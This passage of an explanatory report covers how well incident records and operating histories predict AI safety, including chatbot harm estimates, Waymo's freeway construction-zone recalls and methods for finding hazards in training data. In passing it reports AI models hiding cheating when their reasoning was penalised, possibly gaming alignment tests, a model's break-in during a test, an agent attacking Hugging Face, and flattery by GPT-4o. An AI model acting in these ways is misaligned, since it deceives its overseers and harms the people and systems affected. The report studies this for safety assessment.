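| Share with harmful replies | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the database entries would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

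The fall is less certain than the table makes it look. Mengesha and colleagues based all of it on OpenAI's figures for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and an update in October, and applied those figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had tested its models on challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for an average one. The estimate also treats teenagers the same as adults, although most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use character-based chatbots designed to agree with them. After allowing roughly for error, they give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use did not, 10% that both rose, and 32% that no clear trend exists.

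A harmful reply also doesn't necessarily lead to an injury. Neither the estimates nor the two and twelve entries show how many people hurt themselves because of a chatbot in either year.

### Fixing what the record contains

Developers retrain learned systems on the failures they have recorded, so the failures that remain are increasingly of kinds that go unrecorded. Suppose a company's delivery robots fail 100 times per million deliveries, 80 times in ways that its log records and 20 times in ways that it doesn't. Engineers retrain the robots on the recorded failures, which eliminates 90% of those failures but none of the others. The recorded rate falls from 80 per million to 8, while the true rate falls only from 100 to 28. The share of failures that go unrecorded rises from one in five to five in seven.

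When engineers fix a reported bug in ordinary software, they can usually see what was wrong with the code. Retraining a neural network only pushes it towards outputs that no longer count as the recorded failure, and it may do so by changing whatever made the failure visible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment with models that write out their reasoning before they act. When researchers penalised reasoning about how to cheat, models could learn to hide the misbehaviour. Similarly, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests whose results companies publish.

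OpenAI's updates may have had a milder effect of this sort. They greatly reduced harmful replies in tests of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But those tests may not have represented users who are in danger and never mention suicide, and such users may now account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

The entries in a database also describe older systems, which people used for other purposes. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They started with a list of failure modes that earlier researchers had compiled from 283 AI incidents. They had to add categories because the list covered engineering failures, while many of the newer incidents came from how people used the systems, including malicious use. In an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, the vast majority harmed the person using the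 system, but most of the 499 harmed someone else. A company that had relied on the older pattern would have concentrated on protecting its own users.

That comparison suggests that old categories predict new incidents poorly, but it doesn't test this directly. Allmendinger and colleagues ran a related test of what companies foresaw. Companies that file with the US securities regulator must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted these risks and AI incidents into the same 24 types. In 1,049 of 1,901 incidents (55%), the company had not named that type of risk beforehand. It did so afterwards in only 99 of those cases.

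Sorting the risks into seven broad types, rather than finer ones, lowers the share of incidents whose risk type companies named neither before nor after from 50% to 42%. The filings also reflect what lawyers thought investors should know, and engineers may have expected hazards that the lawyers left out. This may be why the filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

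### When nothing has happened

Assessors also treat the absence of incidents as evidence of safety, which is reasonable up to a point. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

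The break-in that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model. It had happened in January, so when METR wrote about the model, a serious incident had already occurred that nobody knew about. The break-in took place in a test rather than in public use and was far from catastrophic, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it does mean the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

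How much a clean record should reassure an assessor depends on how likely it is that a dangerous system would have caused an incident by now, and that someone would have noticed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and an 80% chance that a dangerous system would have caused an incident by now. If people notice 90% of incidents, a clean record lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to 3%. If they notice only 20%, the chance falls only to 8.5%. And if the system isn't yet capable of causing a serious incident, a clean record is no evidence of how it would behave if it became capable.

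In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right on both points, the absence of a catastrophe so far offers little reassurance about more capable models. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

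Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument much like the delivery company's, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The report also relies on other evidence, including alignment tests and experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be misleading.

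An incident record can also be empty because the system that detects incidents was not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An assessor who counted blocked requests would have found none in those chats, whatever the contractors had asked.

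### What companies have to report

Laws can force companies to disclose more, but existing laws cover few systems and few kinds of harm. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine and hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would consider serious, and that nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

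The EU has also postponed its obligations for high-risk systems through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026). However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a change that gives the AI Office more power to supervise some systems and has it receive serious incident reports.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must report:

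- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* indicates that the reports also cover dangerous deception by models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

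A frontier model that broke into a stranger's computer without injuring anyone would not count as a loss of control under this definition. The delivery company makes no frontier models, so SB 53 would not require it to report even a death. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers under the law were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The reports must give the date and nature of the incident, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mentions no requirement to say how much people had used the system. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an incident rate. The public will see only anonymised yearly totals, which the state will publish from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically on AI incidents.

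### What records are good for

A single well-documented entry shows that something can happen, even if the database is biased and therefore a poor guide to how often it happens. Many entries can also reveal hazards that tests of a model would miss. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm was associated less often with defects in the model than with misuse, poor oversight or the setting in which people used it.

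A weapon detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Detectors will sometimes make such mistakes, but this one became dangerous because nobody had to check the alarm before armed police responded. In a test of the detector alone, the same mistake would have counted as one more false positive. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional because the two people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong.

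Publicity can also make companies more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

Aviation is the strongest precedent for learning from shared incident records. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that shared incident databases have received much of the credit for safer commercial flying, and that they inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID). But specialist teams investigate aircraft accidents at length, while the AIID relies on news reports that rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. Its editors have asked developers to supply the missing information, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received an official response.

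People can learn as much from an AI incident as from an air crash if someone investigates it properly. Regulators published detailed reports on the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. A researcher used these reports and press coverage to identify 24 sources of risk, some in the technology and others in how the organisation worked. Such investigations are rare. After an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

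Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep much fuller data on incidents with agents: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. In their example, a customer-service agent looks up each customer's past orders. If the order system limits the number of requests, the agent will sometimes fail to get the orders and will give generic advice instead. Someone who reads only the conversation might blame the model and miss the real cause, which the tool's log would show.

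Some causes are visible only to the developer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and even OpenAI was unsure why. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

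A database entry for the port city accident that reads "cyclist injured near delivery robot" would add one to a count but wouldn't explain the cause. The robot's video and planned route might show that its software had mistaken a lowered kerb for more pavement. The company could then check every lowered kerb in the city, including those where nobody has fallen yet, and add them to its simulated tests.

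## Robotaxis on freeways and in new cities

Few learned systems have a record as long or as public as Waymo's robotaxis. In February 2026, the cars passed 200 million miles driven without a human driver. By then the company had begun taking passengers onto freeways and was moving into more cities, so its experience since then is a good test of how well a safe record predicts safety in new conditions.

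Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety page. They drove about 242 million of those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts the total at 127 million at the end of September 2025, so the cars drove about half of the miles in the following nine months.

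### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's researchers calculate the company's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it must report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by the miles driven. For the human rate, they use police records and traffic counts from the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Dense districts generally have more crashes, so the researchers weight each district's human rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The delivery company could reweight its robots' campus record in the same way. The researchers also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them nationally are not reported to the police.

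A peer-reviewed study published in 2025 covered Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists the study's main results: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

The results for 271.3 million miles are similar or better. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had 3. For crashes with any reported injury, the numbers are about 1,024 and 183. The most common types were:

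| Injury crashes by type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

These counts include every crash regardless of fault. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, perhaps because other drivers can still run into a car that brakes correctly.

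A forecast of the crash rate based on the first 56.7 million miles would have been about right for the next 215 million, even though Waymo kept changing its software and added Atlanta to the data. Austin had the highest overall crash rate in Jang's estimates but has the lowest rate of injury crashes among the five areas.

The benchmark's 32% correction for unreported crashes is a national figure, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares the cars with current human driving, not with a sober, attentive person. Waymo says a separate rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. The greater safety of newer cars explains little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims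 over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that total combines all of Waymo's software versions, because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

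The comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't measure how the cars do there. It also counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car in traffic. If a robotaxi drives through a line of cones and passes road workers without hitting anyone, its crash rate does not change.

### From city streets to freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026). The first problems listed in its recall filings occurred in April 2026, and the company has not published how many freeway miles preceded them. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that Waymo's total mileage had passed 220 million by the end of March. That is about 90 million more than six months earlier, which gives a rough upper limit for the freeway miles. The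 number is probably much smaller, because the total includes all types of road and Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited.

Even millions of freeway miles may include few closed lanes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo drove 9 million freeway miles and met a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, or 90 times. By the rule of three, handling all 90 correctly would rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%.

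NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the best source for what happened next. Waymo wrote it because US rules require manufacturers to describe a defect and its remedy to the regulator. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane and into the construction area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

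Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. NHTSA's letter described only the result, that the software may let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving.

The record clearly failed the first of the four conditions for using it, because it was made on city streets and included no closed freeway ramps or lanes. The priority the software gave to other hazards suggests that the record failed the second condition too. The cars must have met plenty of cones on city streets, but they would rarely have had to weigh them against a truck merging at 65 miles per hour. Software that handles cones well on a street can still make the wrong choice when something else on the road looks more dangerous.

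Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. When a company owns its cars, a recall can involve only a software update. From 16 June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

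### The November ban

Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes, at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's next filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

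| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving and improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving and installed new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Changed the software again |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped all freeway driving and announced a recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses robotaxis, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers both of the company's permits, for public service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, so the three cars are probably among the eight in the filing. Waymo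 then stopped freeway rides in every market. This was the second halt in California within a year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and another over how they handle intersections where police direct traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. For closed lanes, the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

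Waymo and the state describe the same events differently. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and stresses that nobody reported a collision or an injury. The company calls recalls a standard step as its cars take on more complex environments. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department reached this view after earlier corrective actions and restrictions had failed to stop the entries.

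The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven entries would still have a 5% chance of producing none. This calculation also favors Waymo by treating the eleven entries as independent.

The failures in the table probably weren't independent. At least 15 of the 24 happened on three days, probably because many cars with the same software met the same closure, or similar ones, within hours. When one robotaxi misreads a closure, the robotaxis behind it may well do the same, whereas a human driver who misreads a line of cones has no effect on how the next driver reads them. A fleet can therefore go months without a failure and then have seven in a day. Its average failure rate may be no worse than that of human drivers, but road workers would face several failures close together.

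### Police, floodwater and school buses

California also cited an encounter with the highway patrol on Highway 280. Officers were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that others can clear the road ahead. Rivers says a Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police car.

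City streets have no close equivalent of a traffic break, and the usual response there to a police car with flashing lights is to let it pass. As with the delivery robots' asphalt rule, miles of correct driving on city streets can't show whether a network has learned only that response or something closer to Hogan's understanding of what police want when they block a road.

The recall about police directing traffic followed a collision on a different kind of road. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car presumably moved off when it lost sight of the officer. The company finished updating its software on 6 November. Police direct traffic in every city, and Waymo's cars must have encountered them many times. Officers are much less often hidden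 from view in the middle of a signal, so the record was most likely still too short to include enough such moments.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 cars. Slowing without stopping is sensible on most wet roads, because a car that stops on a fast road may cause a crash. But a long record of crossing puddles safely did not show that the same response would be wrong in deep water.

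This case also shows that recognising an unusual situation does not guarantee a safe response. The car's sensors had detected the water, but the car still did not respond safely. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This approach is crude, but it doesn't depend on the car making a better decision or require engineers to know how the software will behave in every depth of water.

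The school-bus cases had more to do with a software change than with a new place. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble around stopped school buses. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes wrongly determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on. Miles driven before the change no longer showed how the system behaved, even on the same roads and around the same buses.

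Poor recording could have hidden this hazard as well. There were no collisions, so the hazard did not appear in the crash rate. The first event Waymo found, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a police citation, and the company discovered it through its own monitoring. In October, it noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that schools also recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

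### What carried over and what did not

Waymo argues on its safety page that its crash rate would not be so low unless its cars could handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument is good for situations common enough to affect the rate, but weak for closed freeway lanes. Even if the benchmark had included freeways and each of the 13 cars that entered construction zones in April and May had injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

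So the low crash rate may well have carried over to freeways, even though the kinds of hazard changed. Nobody outside the company can check this yet, because Waymo has not published a freeway crash rate. Human drivers sometimes drive into construction zones too, but the available accounts of the closed-lane entries don't include how often they do. Waymo's cars may do it less often per mile than people. A regulator might still object, because a closed lane protects workers standing on the road who have little chance of getting out of the way.

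Operating records also have a fair defence here. The record from city streets did not reveal the problem with closed lanes, but the record from freeways did, within about six months and without any reported injury. Closed lanes were a known hazard after the June recall. The entries in October and November were failures of that known kind, and the repair had not carried over.

Waymo had tried three repairs. It made changes in April after cars drove past signs for closed ramps, but other cars later drove between cones. The October entries came after the June software, and three more came after the change on 6 November. One plausible explanation is that each repair taught the cars to handle the known cases but not to stay out of closed lanes in general, though the published accounts don't establish this. A change in the system may also explain the recurrence, since in June only fifth-generation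 cars could drive on freeways without a human driver, whereas the November recall also covers the sixth generation. The repair may still have helped somewhat. Waymo had a larger fleet by the autumn, so entries per freeway mile may have fallen even though the problem returned.

At the end of September, there was only weak evidence that the June repair had worked. The published accounts list no entries in the 14 weeks after freeway rides resumed, but there had been only three days with entries in roughly 26 weeks of service before the repair. At that rate, we would expect about 1.6 such days in 14 weeks, and there would be about a 20% chance of none even if the repair had done nothing.

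The school-bus repair may also have worked less well than it first seemed. Waymo finished installing it in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the company's cars to check whether it had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the installation, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

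Waymo operates in 15 US cities, but its published comparison with human drivers covers only five areas. The company says its good results so far should increase confidence that it will do similarly well elsewhere, and the evidence supports this for ordinary street driving. But neither Waymo's data nor the human benchmark includes much snow. A low crash rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles is decent evidence of how safely the cars will handle intersections in a snowy city such as Denver, but it is almost no help in predicting how they will respond to traffic cones half buried in snow.

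## Finding hazards in the training data

Gaps and oddities in the training data are among the few warnings that engineers can find before a learned system is deployed. For example, a company with driving data from Phoenix can check how often the data includes traffic cones half buried in snow before it sends its cars to Denver. Some methods of looking for such problems need only the data, while others also need the trained model or a list of harms to check for.

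### Coverage analysis

The simplest method is to count the training examples for each combination of conditions in the operational domain. Engineers list the factors that might matter, such as the surface, the weather and the light, and divide each into a few values. They then tag every example with its values and flag the combinations that have too few examples.

Suppose the delivery company has 200,000 training images from the campus. Its engineers choose three factors and get these counts:

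| Surface | Dry, day | Dry, night | Wet, day | Wet, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 61,000 | 9,400 | 14,200 | 1,900 |
| Paving | 83,000 | 11,000 | 17,500 | 1,600 |
| Cobbles | 340 | 12 | 48 | 0 |

The rule of three suggests a minimum of 300 images per cell. If the engineers keep 300 images of one kind out of training and the finished network gets all of them right, they can rule out an error rate above about 1% for that kind. Three of the twelve cells, all of them cobbles, have too few images for even that test.

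A gap in the training data matters only if the new site contains what is missing or rare. Cobbles appear in 0.2% of the campus images. If they appear in 30% of scenes in the old centre of the port city, they will be 150 times as common there, so the company should photograph wet cobbles at night before it sends any robots. It could ignore the gap if it were moving to a second campus with no cobbles.

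Counting can also reveal a possible shortcut. Suppose the engineers tabulate the images by surface and by whether vehicles drive on it. Apart from the 400 images of cobbles, the campus images fill only two cells, asphalt with vehicles and paving without them. This pattern could have taught the robots to keep off asphalt. An engineer who noticed the empty cell for paving with vehicles would have good reason to ask about trams.

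The same kind of table works for language models. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of Claude 4's misbehaviour as an agent to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The developers could have found this gap before training by counting the safety examples with and without tools, if they had thought that tools mattered.

But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of factors. Three factors gave 12 cells. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, and putting 300 images in every cell would take 315 million images. Fifteen such factors give more than a billion cells. Nearly all of them will be empty whatever the company does, so a list of the empty cells would be too long to use.

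Engineers can avoid this problem by counting pairs of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 cells. Each image fills 45 cells, so a modest collection can cover them all. However, this method misses hazards that arise only when three factors combine. For example, a robot may cope with wet cobbles, steep cobbles and steep wet asphalt, but still slide on cobbles that are both steep and wet.

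A full cell can also be misleading. Three hundred frames from one video of one lane on one evening contain little more information than a single frame. The tags may be wrong too, because companies with millions of images usually leave the tagging to another trained model, which may make its worst mistakes on the unusual images that the count is supposed to find.

### HAZOP

Coverage analysis starts from a list of factors. One way to build the list is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers have used since the 1970s. A team of experts divides a plant into parts called nodes and picks an attribute of each, such as the flow through a pipe. They combine the attribute with short guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of" to describe deviations from the design, such as "no flow" or "more flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm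 could follow and what would prevent it.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the method to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They treated data collection, labelling and preparation as nodes, as a study of a chemical plant would treat pumps and valves. They also adapted the guidewords, so that "less", which might mean too little water in a plant, meant too little data, and "part of" meant an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They added new guidewords, including "wrong", "perturbed" (for tampering by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

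One of Qi and colleagues' entries combines "incapable" with the labelling step. In this entry, incomplete data lead to low prediction accuracy. They call this a latent hazard because a network can't damage anything until its output reaches the vehicle's hardware. As countermeasures, they suggest checking the labels and requiring a minimum reliability for critical objects. The data could be incomplete if, for example, labellers skipped every murky image in which they couldn't make out the dock. The network would then train only on images of clear water.

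The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, added the guideword "insufficient" to its *Data Safety Guidance*. It also added a "Goldilocks" property, which means having neither too much data nor too little. The guidance collects accidents and incidents in which data may have been a cause, including one in which Excel silently deleted Covid-19 test results. A team that had applied the guideword "part of" to copying results into a spreadsheet might have anticipated the loss.

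For the delivery company, a study of the training data could begin like this:

| Step | Guideword | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Less | Which hours, seasons or surfaces have few images? |
| Collecting images | More | Does one busy route supply most of them? |
| Choosing images to label | Part of | Do people skip the blurred or confusing ones? |
| Labelling surfaces | Wrong | Would everyone label paving with rails in it as a road? |

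The team could find the tram hazard by asking the last question, even though the dataset contains no trams. HAZOP's main advantage over counting is that the team can use what its members know about the world, including things that never appeared in the data.

This also means that the result depends on who does the analysis. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guidewords is "quite subjective" and that experts may use different ones for the same cause. The entries can also be vague. "Low prediction accuracy" is a fair description of what bad labels lead to, but an engineer needs to know in which situations the accuracy will be low. The underwater vehicle study illustrates how to use the method, but it doesn't compare the team's list with the vehicle's later failures, so it isn't evidence of how many hazards such a study finds.

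### Slice discovery

Once engineers have a trained network, they can work backwards from its mistakes. A slice is a group of examples that have something in common. Slice discovery searches automatically for slices on which a model does much worse than average, so engineers don't have to list the factors first.

The input is a trained model and a set of labelled test examples. In a typical version, a network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm groups images with similar embeddings, calculates the model's error rate in each group and ranks the groups. A person then looks at the worst groups and tries to work out what the images in each one share. The engineers might find a group of 50 images in which the robots' network is wrong 20 times, and see that they all show low winter sun reflected from wet paving.

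A search through many groups will also find some with high error rates that are due only to chance. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images of every kind, and the algorithm forms 1,000 groups of 50 images. The chance that a given group contains eight or more errors is about 0.3%, so about three groups will have an error rate of 16% or more by chance alone. Engineers can guard against this by collecting fresh images of the suspected kind and testing the network again. Salaudeen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they checked their group of chest X-rays on models that had not been used to choose it. A slice can also be hard to name. A radiologist who looked through those X-rays might not have noticed anything unusual.

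Slice discovery is good at finding factors that nobody thought of, as long as the labelled data contain examples of them. For example, the algorithm can't group images of trams if the data contain none.

### Data attribution

Data attribution is the search for the training examples that did most to produce a given output. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Repeating this for each of a million examples would take too much computation, so researchers use methods that need less. Barez and colleagues survey several, from searching the training text for word-for-word matches with an output to estimates based on gradients.

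The idea behind the gradient methods fits in one line. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong it is. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on an example z rises as each parameter increases. A training step on z moves the parameters a small distance η against this gradient. For some other pair of input and output, z′, the loss then changes by approximately

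−η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the total is positive and training on z lowers the loss on z′, which makes the output in z′ more likely. Engineers can calculate this score for every training example and look at those with the highest scores.

Suppose the delivery company gives its network a photograph of tram rails in pale paving, and the network classifies the track as a footpath. The highest-scoring training examples would probably be hundreds of photographs of campus footpaths with similar paving. An engineer who saw them would have a good idea of what the network had learned.

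*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this approach on language models. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless-looking instructions can make it easier to get the model to break its safety rules, and a small share of the examples seems to cause most of the damage. Those examples usually look as innocent as the rest, so the paper finds them by comparing each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe behaviour. The method also works to some extent for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. The gradients of insecure code aligned with those of unrelated harmful behaviour, with a best score of 0.865 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

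The scores are only estimates, because the formula describes one small step, while real training takes thousands and the gradients change along the way. A bigger limitation for anticipating hazards is that the calculation needs a z′, so someone must already have seen the bad output or at least suspected it. In the tram example, the company had to think of photographing a tram track, and by then it had found the hazard.

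### Predicting behaviour before training

It would be better still to know what a dataset will do to a model before training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to estimate this for language models. It has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the model as it is, and record its hidden state in every layer at the last token. The hidden state is a list of numbers that represents what the model has read so far.
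2. Average these lists over all the examples. The result, h, is a signature of the dataset.
3. Ask the model test questions while adding the signature to its internal activity a at each layer, so that a becomes a + αh. The number α controls the strength.
4. Count how many of the answers are biased or unsafe. That share is the prediction.

The model's parameters never change. Wang and colleagues reason that the signature contains faint traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding it to the model's activity makes those traces strong enough to see. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. They tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model's output still made sense.

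To test the method, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on four datasets. They then gave it 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, ten times each:

| Training data | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some on safety | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions, none on safety | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
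| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

The method got the direction of the change right every time, but not always the size. For the harmless instructions that never mention safety, it predicted a rise of more than 11 points when the actual rise was 4. For secure code, it predicted a rise of 4 points when the actual rise was 7.

The ranking is a more serious problem. A company that used the predictions to choose the safest of the four datasets would have picked the insecure code. The dataset that did the least damage was the one with instructions on safety, which the method ranked third. (Insecure code did less damage than secure code here, but the prompts measure how well a model resists attack, which is different from how often it misbehaves unprovoked.)

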